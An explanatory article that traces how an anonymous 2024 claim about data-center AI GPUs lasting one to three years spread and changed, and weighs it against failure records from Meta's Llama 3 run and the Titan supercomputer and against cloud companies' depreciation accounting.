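# The 2024 claim that data-center AI GPUs last only one to three years

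## What was claimed, who said it, and how it spread

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Chipmakers first designed GPUs to draw images for computer games. The same ability suits AI, because training a model and running it for users (called inference) both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. AI companies run tens of thousands of data-center GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, in racks that need heavy cooling because a single H100 draws about 700 watts.

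In October 2024 the technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that data-center AI GPUs last only one to three years when AI work keeps them busy. The figure came from one unnamed person, supposedly an employee of Google's parent company, Alphabet. People have repeated it since, often to argue that the AI industry cannot cover its costs. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes their argument that once investors' money runs out, the existing chips will soon be useless, nobody will be able to afford new ones, and the price of using AI will rise sharply.

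### Three kinds of lifespan, two kinds of utilization

Whether any of that follows depends on what "last" means for a GPU. Its physical life is how long it works before it fails beyond repair. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run, or more than a newer chip would earn in the same space and on the same power supply. The two can differ greatly. David Rosenthal, who worked at Nvidia in its first years, gives the example of Bitcoin mining in *Depreciation* (2025), on DSHR's Blog. A mining machine becomes obsolete, even though it still runs, once the Bitcoin it produces no longer covers its electricity bill. By one estimate, that took about 16 months because more efficient machines kept arriving.

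Accounting life, which company filings call "useful life", is the number of years over which an owner spreads a chip's purchase cost in its accounts. The share charged each year is depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. An eight-year life would halve that annual expense. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) compares the figures in circulation: seven to nine years physically, six on the books, and three according to investors who expect the boom to end badly. The gap between "three years" and "six years" may therefore reflect the difference between economic life and accounting life rather than any chip failures.

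The original figure also assumed a "utilization rate" of 60–70%, a term none of the early articles defined. It usually means the share of time a GPU is busy or rented to a customer. AI engineers also use a different measure with a similar name, model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *What Comes Next*, by the cloud company CoreWeave, explains MFU as how much of a GPU's peak throughput turns into progress on the model. A GPU can run all day and still have an MFU of 40%, because it spends part of each second waiting for data from memory or other GPUs.

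The Tom's Hardware article mixes the two measures. A few paragraphs after the 60–70% figure, its author reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 had an MFU of about 38% "and yet" suffered hundreds of interruptions. This wording seems to treat 38% as a light load, but the chips were busy training the model during the 54 days in which the interruptions were counted. The article's first commenter asked what "utilization rate" referred to and got no settled answer. The 60–70% figure most likely refers to the share of time a GPU is in use, because an MFU that high would be far above Meta's, and another early report attached the figure to CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, which rent out GPUs. A GPU in use 65% of the time works about 5,700 hours a year.

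### The source chain

The claim traces back to 23 October 2024, when a pseudonymous technology investor called Tech Fund posted a screenshot of text on X. In it, an unnamed "GenAI principal architect at Alphabet" discussed how long GPUs last. The date comes from the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting.

Anton Shilov then reported the post for Tom's Hardware in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. He described the quotation as "allegedly made" by the architect, acknowledged that Tom's Hardware could not verify the person's name, and concluded that readers "cannot 100% trust their claims". He also vouched for Tech Fund as an investor "with good sources" but did not name any of those sources.

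Shilov nevertheless thought the claim had merit because modern data-center GPUs consume and give off 700 watts or more, which puts a lot of stress on a small piece of silicon. That is a reason to expect some wear, but it isn't enough to estimate a lifespan. A 700-watt chip could last two years or ten, depending on the cooling and how much margin the designers left. Shilov also reported the speaker's suggestion to use the chips less, and noted that cloud companies would be reluctant to do so because idle chips take longer to earn back their cost.

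How GPUs wear out is also open to dispute. Jon Peddie, who runs a graphics-hardware research firm, told the trade publication Network World that the damage comes from switching a chip on and off, because the changes in temperature strain its connections. The only reason he could see for a data-center board to fail was heat from the boards next to it. If he is right, resting a GPU now and then could wear it out faster than running it steadily.

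### Did the article change the meaning?

Goedecke transcribed the key sentence from the screenshot. The speaker supposes a "constant high utilization rate for a year or two" and then says, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". The wording is a little garbled, but it most naturally means that a GPU run hard for its first year or two will last no more than three years in total.

Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, which is about GPUs despite its headline, gives roughly that reading. It says that utilization of 60–70% would cut a GPU's life to three years "instead of the anticipated five", and that operators who used their chips less could still get five.

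Shilov wrote that a GPU at that rate "will typically survive between one and two years, three years at the most". In the transcription, "a year or two" is how long the chip has been working hard, but Shilov's article makes it the chip's lifespan. Against an expected five years, a life of three years is a loss of 40%, and a life of one to two years is a loss of 60–80%. Network World's account contrasts three years with five, so it is unlikely that the speaker gave "a year or two" as a lifespan and immediately corrected it to three years, though the sentence is loose enough to allow that reading, which would support Shilov's version.

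The article probably changed the meaning of the claim, and it made the claim considerably more dramatic. It left out the five-year baseline and the speaker's "I think".

Shilov also changed the speaker's word, transcribed as "lifespan", to "survive". The architect's "anticipated" five years could have meant the time until a company plans to replace its chips, which is closer to economic or accounting life than to physical failure. One sentence isn't enough to settle this, but the advice to use the chips less does suggest physical wear. Every later retelling that mentions dying or worn-out chips depends on the speaker having meant physical wear.

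### Google's denial

A Google spokesperson told Network World by email that the purported comments about GPU utilization and service life "were inaccurate, do not represent how we utilize Nvidia's technology", and did not reflect the company's experience. The spokesperson described that experience as "consistent with industry standards". The site GIXtools reposted the Network World article.

Google is in a position to know how long Nvidia GPUs last, because it rents them out to cloud customers. In its statement, it called them a critical part of its infrastructure. Some people who doubted the original claim were therefore wrong to argue online that Google could have no such experience because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. But a company that rents out GPUs would want to deny that they wear out in two years whether or not it was true. The statement contains no failure rate or typical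 retirement age, and it doesn't define "industry standards". The spokesperson also didn't say whether the original speaker worked at Alphabet, or whether the error was in the 60–70% or the three years. Unlike the original claim, the denial is on the record from a named company, but it is no more useful for estimating how long a GPU works.

Network World concluded that no customers had yet reported data-center GPUs dying early, and it told readers to treat the claim as "speculation, not fact".

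### Who was the speaker?

Goedecke suspects the screenshot came from Tegus, having found other screenshots in the same format among Tech Fund's posts from October 2024, some of them credited to Tegus. Tegus, now part of the research company AlphaSense, arranges calls between investors and industry insiders and sells the transcripts. According to Asplund, in *Engineering leader at Tegus on building a data platform for expert interviews*, access to the transcript library cost $25,000 a seat and brought in more revenue than the fees of $300–400 a call.

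If the screenshot came from Tegus, the speaker was being paid, hundreds of dollars an hour by Goedecke's account, and had a reason to sound sure, since confident experts get invited back. Goedecke also notes that the answer reads like a rough guess. Someone who knew the failure rate of Google's GPUs would presumably have given it. All of this is inferred from the look of a screenshot, though the inferences are reasonable.

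The Hacker News commenter jsnell is harsher, arguing that nobody in such a post would call themselves "GenAI principal architect at Alphabet", and that anyone who really held that title would gain nothing from anonymity, presumably because so few people could hold it. jsnell adds that search engines cannot find the text in the screenshot, and dismisses the whole thing as "made up trash". This too is inference, and weaker than Goedecke's. It assumes that the speaker chose the description, but a company that publishes anonymous interviews might well write its own, vague enough to hide the person and impressive enough to interest a client. A search engine also would not normally find text behind a $25,000 subscription.

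Despite the criticism, Goedecke believes the speaker really was a principal architect working on generative AI, since Tegus would have asked for proof before paying. It seems most plausible that a real insider was answering a question somewhat outside their own work. People who design AI systems do not necessarily see records of which chips a data center discards. The remark would then be an informed guess about what heavy use might do, and such a guess deserves some weight when there is no better evidence.

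### How the caveats fell away

Almost all of this doubt disappeared within a few days. By 25 October 2024, two days after the screenshot appeared, the investing platform Moomoo carried a reposted article, *Datacenter GPUs for AI, shorter lifespan than expected* (2024), that opened with "It has been revealed". The article called the unnamed architect a "Chief AI Architect", described Tech Fund as known for reliable sources, and left out the warning about verification. It also added a claim that some operators were already deliberately limiting their use of GPUs to make them last longer. Shilov had mentioned lower utilization only as an option that most cloud companies would reject.

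The market research firm TrendForce was more careful. Its *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (31 October 2024) kept "may" in the headline and noted that the claim needed further confirmation. But it changed "GenAI" to "general", calling the source "a general architect at Alphabet", and omitted Tech Fund, so a reader would have thought that Tom's Hardware had spoken to an Alphabet employee.

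Other writers shortened the attribution further. Tim Bray's essay *After the Bubble*, which the site SecHub reposted, cites evidence from Meta and "(very unofficially) Google" that GPUs burn out. The Google evidence is the Tom's Hardware article. Bray acknowledges that the source is unofficial, but he still credits Google with a statement it had publicly rejected.

The claim gained the most authority in October 2025, a year after the original post, when Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy repeated it in *Lifespan of AI Chips*. He wrote that technical analyses "have converged" on a useful life of one to three years. The only assessment of physical wear he then described was the unnamed architect's guess, in Shilov's wording, of one to two years normally and three at most. He also stated as fact what Shilov had offered as a thought about 700 watts,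 writing that the thermal and electrical stress "is simply too high".

Kshirsagar invited corrections, and most of the post is about competition between AI companies. Its argument about depreciation would still have some force if the chips never broke. But its one-to-three-year figure combines physical wear with obsolescence, so a reader cannot tell how much of the short life depends on the architect's claim. In a follow-up that December, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), Kshirsagar called the lifespan claim "provocative" and argued instead from rental and resale prices, which are evidence of economic life.

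The follow-up also lists others who had raised similar concerns, including Rosenthal, but he was not a fully independent source. His post of 21 October had recommended Kshirsagar's first piece as "excellent" and quoted it at length without giving the source of its lifespan figure. Rosenthal also had his own reasons for concern, going back to the Bitcoin machines, but they involve the cost of electricity and the arrival of better chips. They do not support the claim that GPUs physically fail within three years.

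By then people were repeating the physical version as fact. A commenter on Hacker News wrote in December 2025 that "Gpus die after 1-3 years of use" and predicted that today's data centers would become empty warehouses with good networking and cooling. Goedecke quotes another common form of the claim, that GPUs last one to two years, "with some lasting up to 3 years under optimal conditions". The speaker had applied the three-year limit to chips in constant heavy use, which is close to the opposite of optimal conditions.

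The technology site BGR was still repeating the claim in August 2026. Its article, *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, attributes the claim to an anonymous AI architect at Google, citing Tech Fund, and omits both Shilov's warning and Google's denial. It gives five years as the maximum life of even a lightly used GPU, whereas Network World had described five years as the normal expectation. BGR calculates that a large data center may go through at least 300,000 GPUs in the time a gamer wears out one. The article also reports that Google has seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still running at 100% utilization, and attributes their long life to being built for AI work.

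## What failure records show about how long GPUs work

Shilov's article also contains better evidence than the quotation it reports. In 2024 Meta published a count of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Shilov calculated that about 9% of the GPUs would fail each year at this rate, and he thought the result "quite favorable" for the H100.

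He also repeated an error from Meta's table, though it does not affect the 9% figure. The table gives the 148 interruptions as 30.1% of the total, but the correct share is 35.3%. The error seems to be in the percentage, because the table's counts add up to 419 but its percentages add up to only about 95%.

### From 54 days to a yearly rate

The two counts together make 220 failures, which scale up to a year like this:

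220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

Meta's table also lists 48 less common GPU faults, such as overheating and silent calculation errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, includes these in its count of 268 failures, which raises the annualized failure rate to about 11%. That is one failure for every nine years of GPU operation, which engineers call the mean time between failures (MTBF).

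Shilov multiplied his 9% by three and got a loss of 27% over three years. This is slightly too high, because each year's 9% applies only to the GPUs that are still working. At a constant rate of 9.1%, the share that survives three years is exp(−0.091 × 3), or about 76%. Half the GPUs would still be working after seven and a half years.

If GPUs lasted only one to three years, Meta would have recorded far more failures. Its GPUs ran for about 2,400 GPU-years over the 54 days. If half of all GPUs failed within two years, at a steady rate, that would have produced about 840 failures. Even a median life of three years would have produced about 560. Meta recorded 268, and only 419 interruptions of any kind, including those caused by software bugs and bad network cables.

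### What the Llama 3 figures leave out

A GPU fault can interrupt a training run of this kind even if a restart clears it, because thousands of GPUs work in step and one fault can stop them all. On one research cluster in November 2024, for example, a GPU had a memory error that its built-in correction could not fix. The machine was accepting new jobs again about 19 hours later, after a reset that took the bad memory out of use. Meta's count would include a fault like that, so the true rate of permanent failure is probably well below 9%. The count would also miss any GPU that technicians found broken during planned maintenance, but that error is smaller.

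The bigger problem is that 54 days of data cannot show wear-out, meaning a failure rate that rises with age. Meta's chips can't have been much more than a year and a half old, because the generation that includes the H100 first appears in Epoch AI's tally of installed hardware at the start of 2023. Meta's figures could have looked the same even if H100s ran well for two years and then failed together in the third. The comparison with 840 failures is therefore evidence against a steady rate of early failures, but it cannot rule out a sudden jump in failures at three years.

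Shilov thought it likely that GPUs fail more often after their first year, though he gave no evidence. The failure rate could also decline at first, because new equipment often has many early failures from defective units.

### How GPUs age

Heat speeds up most of the ways electronics age, including electromigration, in which current slowly pushes metal atoms along a chip's wires until a gap opens or two wires touch. Changes in temperature also wear out solder joints. A chip and the board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints between them, and cracks can grow. Small components on the board can also corrode.

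Higher utilization therefore has mixed effects. Constant work makes a GPU run hotter and carry more current, but repeated stopping and starting puts it through more temperature cycles, as Peddie pointed out. Training involves some of both. Meta found that tens of thousands of its GPUs could raise or cut their power use at the same moment, for instance when they all paused to save a copy of the model, causing swings of tens of megawatts. A utilization rate of 60–70% is of little use for judging wear unless the GPU's temperatures are also known. Some readers who commented on Shilov's article argued that an owner who wanted chips to last would do better to limit their power or peak speed than to leave them idle.

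### Titan's first years and its bad resistor

Only a fleet that has run for years can show how GPUs wear out. The best-documented such fleet was in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from late 2012 until August 2019.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018) report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan at first had about one failure a week across the whole machine, while the laboratory had expected one a day. Failures started to climb in July 2015. At the worst point, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each containing one GPU.

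By late 2016 engineers had traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU, not in the GPU chip itself. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, identifies the faulty part as a resistor that was not made to resist sulfur. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit permanently. This could happen even when the GPU was idle, because it only required a current through the resistor.

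Nvidia no longer made the K20X, so Oak Ridge could not replace every card. It had swapped 9,500 by July 2017, starting with those that Nvidia's model picked as most likely to fail. Annualized rates make the different periods easier to compare:

| Fleet and period | Failures | Annualized rate |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, 2013 to mid-2015 | 1 a week among 18,688 GPUs | 0.3% |
| Titan at its worst, 2016 | 12 a day among 18,688 GPUs | 23% |
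| Titan after the swap, older GPUs | 5 a day among 9,188 GPUs | 20% |
| Titan after the swap, newer GPUs | 1 a day among 9,500 GPUs | 4% |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 2024 | 220 in 54 days among 16,384 GPUs | 9% |

At a constant failure rate of 23% a year, half a fleet would fail within three years. So for a while Titan lost GPUs about as fast as the 2024 claim implies, but only because of a defective part. The newer GPUs, in the same room and with the same users, failed at about a fifth of the rate of the older ones. Some of that gap may be due to the difference in age, and both rates are rounded because Zimmer and colleagues used them in a simplified example.

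Titan also shows how little a short record can reveal. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. It covered memory errors too large to correct and lost connections between a GPU and its node's main processor, both typical of the bad resistor. The lost connections and the first wave of memory errors both peaked when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old.

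The researchers modeled the lost connections with a Weibull curve, a standard formula for lifetimes. A "shape" of 1 means the risk of failure stays constant, and a higher number means it rises with age. Their fit implies a shape of about 5, at which a three-year-old GPU is roughly 16 times as likely to fail in the next week as an 18-month-old one. Anyone who had watched Titan for 54 days in 2013 would have seen about eight failures and no sign that the failure rate would later rise.

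Cooling also made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and GPUs at the top failed sooner. Min and colleagues also found shorter lives in the rows near a wall, where heat may have escaped less easily. *SSH-Net* (2026), a neural-network reanalysis of the same records, again finds the highest risk in the top third of the cabinets and the lowest in the bottom third. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, call overheating a major cause of GPU failure. These findings support Shilov's general worry about heat.

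### Over 95% at three years, or a failure every 2.9 years?

*GPU lifetimes on Titan supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, and two recent readings of it seem to contradict each other. Goedecke reads its survival chart as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in the coolest third of the cabinets survived three years. Epoch AI takes from it a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU, which at a constant failure rate would leave only 36% of GPUs without a failure after three years.

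Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. A survival chart tracks each GPU until its first failure or its removal, but an MTBF can count many failures of the same GPU. That could easily happen on Titan, because the operators removed a GPU only after several memory errors, and a bad one could ruin several jobs first.

The totals also show that 2.9 years cannot be the average life of a Titan GPU. One failure every 2.9 years would mean about 34,000 failures in 100,000 GPU-years. Min and colleagues found recorded failures in only 4,220 of the 19,319 GPUs in their data, or 22%. The other 78% were still working when Titan shut down or when Oak Ridge removed them. The 2.9-year figure may include repeated errors or describe only the bad years. Epoch AI itself treats it as a lower bound on lifespan, because not every failure is fatal.

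Goedecke's figure has the opposite weakness, since he chose the best-cooled GPUs to separate the life of a GPU from the effects of poor cooling. The choice matters little for the first few years, because at one failure a week, fewer than 1% of all Titan's GPUs would have failed by mid-2015. It matters much more at six years, when, by Goedecke's reading, survival even in the coolest third ranged from over 90% for the best-placed GPUs to just over 60% for the worst-placed.

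The planned replacements also make the later years harder to interpret. Goedecke says the study tries to allow for them, but he hasn't looked into how. The usual method counts a GPU removed in working order as a survivor up to that day, then drops it from the calculation. This works well if the removed GPUs are typical of the rest. Oak Ridge deliberately removed the ones most likely to fail, so the remaining GPUs were less likely to fail than average, and the six-year figures are probably too high. Comparing GPUs in similar positions corrects for part of this, since position was one of the factors in Nvidia's model.

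The problem should barely affect the three-year figure, because the replacement GPUs date from 2016 onward, when most of the original ones were already about three years old. I therefore trust "over 95% at three years" for well-cooled GPUs on Titan, and treat the six-year figures as optimistic.

The number of GPUs Titan used makes them look shorter-lived than they were. More than 30,000 passed through its 18,688 slots in nearly seven years, but 9,500 of the additional GPUs were installed during the resistor swap, and many of the GPUs they replaced still worked.

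### How far Titan applies to AI data centers

Titan's GPUs were under less strain than an H100 is. A K20X drew at most about 235 watts, a third of the H100's 700. Wang and colleagues found that only about a fifth of Titan's jobs used the GPUs at all, although in 2017 and 2018 the share was over three-quarters for the largest jobs. The record is strong evidence that a GPU can last well beyond three years in a data center, but weaker evidence that it can last that long under constant heavy use.

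OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that ran Titan, retired the machine in its seventh year to make room for Frontier, a much faster one, and not because its chips had worn out.

Other old machines fit the same pattern, though their records are less detailed. Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, Summit, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory ever had to buy a second set. That is only an absence of evidence, but a purchase that large would have been hard to miss. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* (Bode, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an Illinois supercomputer, built partly from the same model of Cray hardware as Titan, that was still in full service eight years after it opened. But many of a machine's parts can be replaced while it is in service, so its age doesn't set a firm minimum for how long its GPUs last.

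Goedecke also cites a Hacker News commenter who said their university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That is under 4% a year, close to the rate for Titan's newer GPUs. This is one anonymous person's recollection, so it is about as reliable as the original claim.

### What companies say about their old chips

In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that AWS had never retired a server containing A100s. Goedecke, who reports the remark, notes that Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024. The oldest would have been nearly six years old at the time of the remark. If GPUs lasted at most three years, every A100 made from 2020 to 2022 would have failed by the end of 2025.

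Like Google, AWS rents out Nvidia GPUs and has an interest in saying that they last. Its statement could also be true even if individual GPUs failed, because a server usually holds eight A100s and AWS could replace them one at a time without retiring the server. Goedecke suggests that the company might have a stock of unused A100s to swap in. Still, he doubts that an executive would simply lie about a concrete technical fact, and the statement at least comes from a named person who can be held accountable for it.

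Google's statement about its eight-year-old TPUs is less useful here. It suggests that an AI chip can survive years of constant work, but TPUs are not Nvidia GPUs. The statement also covers only the chips that survived, with no figure for how many Google installed. The A100s still available to rent are also only the survivors, and while some may date from 2020, others may be only two or three years old.

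## What GPU lifespan means for depreciation and profits

The failure records suggest that most GPUs could physically last the five or six years that large companies assume in their accounts. The accounts could still be wrong, because a company chooses a chip's accounting life when the chip is new and has to guess both how long it will work and how long it will be worth running.

Cloud companies generally use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset, minus what they expect to get for it at the end (its residual value), evenly over its useful life. For example, a $36,000 server with a six-year life and no residual value is depreciated by $6,000 a year. If the owner decides after two years that the server will last only five, the remaining $24,000 is spread over three years, and the annual charge rises to $8,000. The charges for the first two years don't change. If the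 owner scraps the server early, its remaining value on the books becomes an expense immediately.

Two companies can correctly assign different useful lives to the same chip. Under both US and international rules, an asset's useful life is how long the company that owns it expects to use it (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). A company that planned to sell the $36,000 server after three years for $15,000 would record $7,000 a year in depreciation, not much more than the company that kept it for six years.

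### The lives companies use

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 years | 3 to 4 in 2020, to 5 in 2022, to 6 in 2024, back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | up to 6 years | 4 to 6 in 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | 4 to 5, then to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | 5 to 6 in 2024 |

The dates for Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle come from The Economist, as quoted on DSHR's Blog. Microsoft's annual report gives only a range of two to six years. Among companies that mainly rent out GPUs, theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* lists CoreWeave at six years, Lambda at five and Nebius at four, as of 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026), CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to a six-year straight-line schedule.

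Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows that Amazon's 2024 extension of equipment life cut its depreciation by $3.2 billion that year and added $2.5 billion to net income. Amazon partly reversed the extension in 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development. It expected the shorter life to reduce that year's operating profit by about $700 million, or 1%. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* shows that the change actually added $1.4 billion to depreciation and cut net income by $1.0 billion. The forecast was probably lower because it left out equipment that Amazon had yet to buy. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

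In the same month, Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the change reduced depreciation in 2025 by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion. Critics cite the contrast with Amazon as evidence that managers pick whichever number suits them, though Meta's 5.5 years falls between the five and six that Amazon uses.

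The useful lives that companies publish also cover far more than GPUs. Most of the extensions came before the AI building boom, when ordinary servers made up more of the total. Cooper mainly objects that US rules do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $100 million system contains $60 million of chips that last four years and $40 million of other equipment that lasts ten. Depreciation would be $19 million a year for the first four years if the parts were depreciated separately, but $16.7 million a year on a single six-year schedule. The single schedule would make early profits look too high, even if six years were a reasonable average.

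Some recent changes apply to assets other than chips. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the estimated useful life of its data-center buildings from 15 to 25 years. Fortune (2026) reports that this reclassifies some leases, which lowers the capital spending Microsoft reports but not what it actually spends.

### A worked example

Suppose a company buys $40 billion of hardware every year, starting from nothing, and charges a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. In billions of dollars, its annual charges are:

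| Year | Three-year life | Six-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |

From year six on, annual depreciation is the same under both schedules. By then the six-year schedule has postponed $60 billion of expense, which stays postponed as long as the company keeps buying at the same rate. If the company stops buying after year six, it still has $40 billion to depreciate under the three-year schedule and $100 billion under the six-year schedule. The longer schedule therefore shifts more of the expense from the boom to the years after it.

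While hardware purchases keep growing, a longer depreciation schedule keeps annual depreciation lower. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, an analysis for the investment firm Research Affiliates, Brightman (2026) puts capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $175 billion in 2023 and a projected $650 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 55% a year. If hardware purchases kept growing at that rate, annual depreciation would equal about 69% of that year's purchases under a three-year schedule and 44% under a six-year schedule.

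Depreciation at Amazon's cloud business rose from 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later, according to Hudson Labs. The operating margin was about 38% in both quarters, so the business has absorbed the increase so far.

### Do long schedules subsidize incumbents?

Kshirsagar bases his argument about competition on a similar calculation. He assumes that Microsoft spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on hardware. He calculates that spreading the hardware cost over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense from $13 billion to $6.5 billion, and he calls the difference a cushion. He argues that this cushion lets Microsoft subsidize OpenAI's computing while business customers are choosing a supplier. By the time the deferred cost appears in Microsoft's accounts, those customers would find it hard to leave.

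His calculation covers only one year's purchases, so it understates the peak gap. If Microsoft buys $40 billion of hardware every year, the gap grows to $20 billion in year three and closes in year six, which fits the three-to-six-year window he describes.

The source of the subsidy is less clear. Microsoft pays for its hardware when it buys it, so a lower depreciation charge gives it no extra cash. A long schedule could still help indirectly. Managers might set prices using reported costs or, as Kshirsagar suggests, investors might provide cheaper capital because they take reported profits at face value. But investors can also see capital spending in the cash-flow statement, and newcomers such as CoreWeave can use six-year schedules too. Incumbents have a bigger advantage in their older businesses, which make enough money to cover losses on AI. Brightman thinks they are accepting such losses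 to protect those businesses, which they could do under any depreciation schedule.

### The case for a short economic life

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called lengthening the assumed lives of assets "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against overpriced shares, had written in July that if Meta's chips have an economic life of two to three years, "most of its 'profits' are materially overstated".

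Companies announce the change and its effect on profit, so "fraud" is a strong word for it. Chanos's "most" also looks too high. Barclays estimated that more realistic depreciation would cut earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 5–10%, though it may have assumed a milder change. Cooper adds that a company gains little in the long run from assuming an unrealistically long life, because it will later have to report higher depreciation or a loss when it retires the equipment early. This restrains companies only weakly while spending is growing quickly, because the correction may be years away.

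The best argument for a short GPU life is that, when a data center's power is limited, old chips take up electricity that better chips could use. Brightman imagines a 50-megawatt data center that cannot get more power from the grid. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, replacing the old ones doubles the center's output on the same supply. An owner who keeps the old chips pays for their electricity and also forgoes that extra output.

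Brightman also modeled the profit on a single H100. He assumed customers rent it 60% of the time, and subtracted running costs, five-year depreciation and an 8% annual return on the money tied up in it. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports a profit of about $36,000 in year two and a loss of more than $4,400 in year four. Brightman concludes that the economic life is closer to three years than five.

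Both results depend heavily on the rental price. Tully gives the year-two profit as a 137% return, which implies the chip cost about $33,000. The chip would have to rent for about $8.50 an hour all year to make $36,000 after depreciation and the return on capital, even with no running costs. Brightman puts the peak price at about $8. He cites open-market prices below $1 for year four. A loss of $4,400 at $1 an hour implies total costs of about $9,700, which a price of $1.84 would have covered.

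The year-four loss also includes about $7,600 for depreciation and the return on capital, which the owner cannot avoid by switching the chip off. Excluding those charges, the chip would still bring in about $3,200 more than it cost to run, and Brightman agrees that it would stay in service. This undercuts his further claim that a three-year life means replacing a third of all hardware each year "just to maintain capacity", because capacity does not fall when a working chip stops earning a good return.

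Only Kshirsagar's original estimate, which relied partly on the unnamed architect, depends on chips wearing out. Chanos wrote about economic life, Burry objected to longer depreciation schedules, and Brightman says that older chips "rarely fail physically".

### Can older chips keep earning?

Nvidia tells its critics that customers move older chips to easier work. theCUBE Research calls this a "value cascade", in which a GPU trains new models for two years, answers users' requests for two more, and then does work that can wait, such as processing large batches of data overnight. Even so, theCUBE expects the big cloud companies to settle on depreciating GPUs over five years rather than six. Ma also reports an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

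Earlier generations did stay in use for a long time. Zeoli notes that Google Cloud switched off its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's cloud kept the V100 for eight years. But the market moved more slowly then. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, and in March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the Blackwell generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100.

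Princeton CITP doubts there will be enough buyers for so many old chips, citing falling rental prices. An H100's rental price fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 on 17 December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar concludes that both prices had fallen to running costs plus a small margin.

That seems too pessimistic. An H100 drawing 700 watts uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or perhaps 14 cents with cooling and the rest of the server. Brightman's figures imply total running costs of roughly 40 cents per rented hour. The A100's price also favors Nvidia more than Kshirsagar allows. He says an A100 costs about a third as much as an H100, yet it rented for 64% as much, so the older chip was earning nearly twice as much rent per dollar of purchase price.

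Rental income covers a GPU's running costs much more easily than its purchase price. At $2.10 an hour and 60% utilization, an H100 would earn about $9,000 a year after running costs, so a $33,000 chip would take more than three and a half years to pay for itself, even without interest. At $1 an hour, it would take ten years. Owners who rented out H100s during the 2024 shortage may have recovered their money quickly, but someone who buys a GPU to rent out at today's lower rates needs it to last longer, and an economic life of three years would be a serious problem.

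The price below $1 is the best evidence for the critics, if it lasts. It comes from early 2026, on the open market where owners sell spare capacity, and Brightman warns that such prices can overshoot. The large cloud companies had barely cut their prices by late 2025. Resale prices are a less useful test, because loan agreements forbid some major owners to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Cape Fear Advisors reports such terms at CoreWeave and two similar companies.

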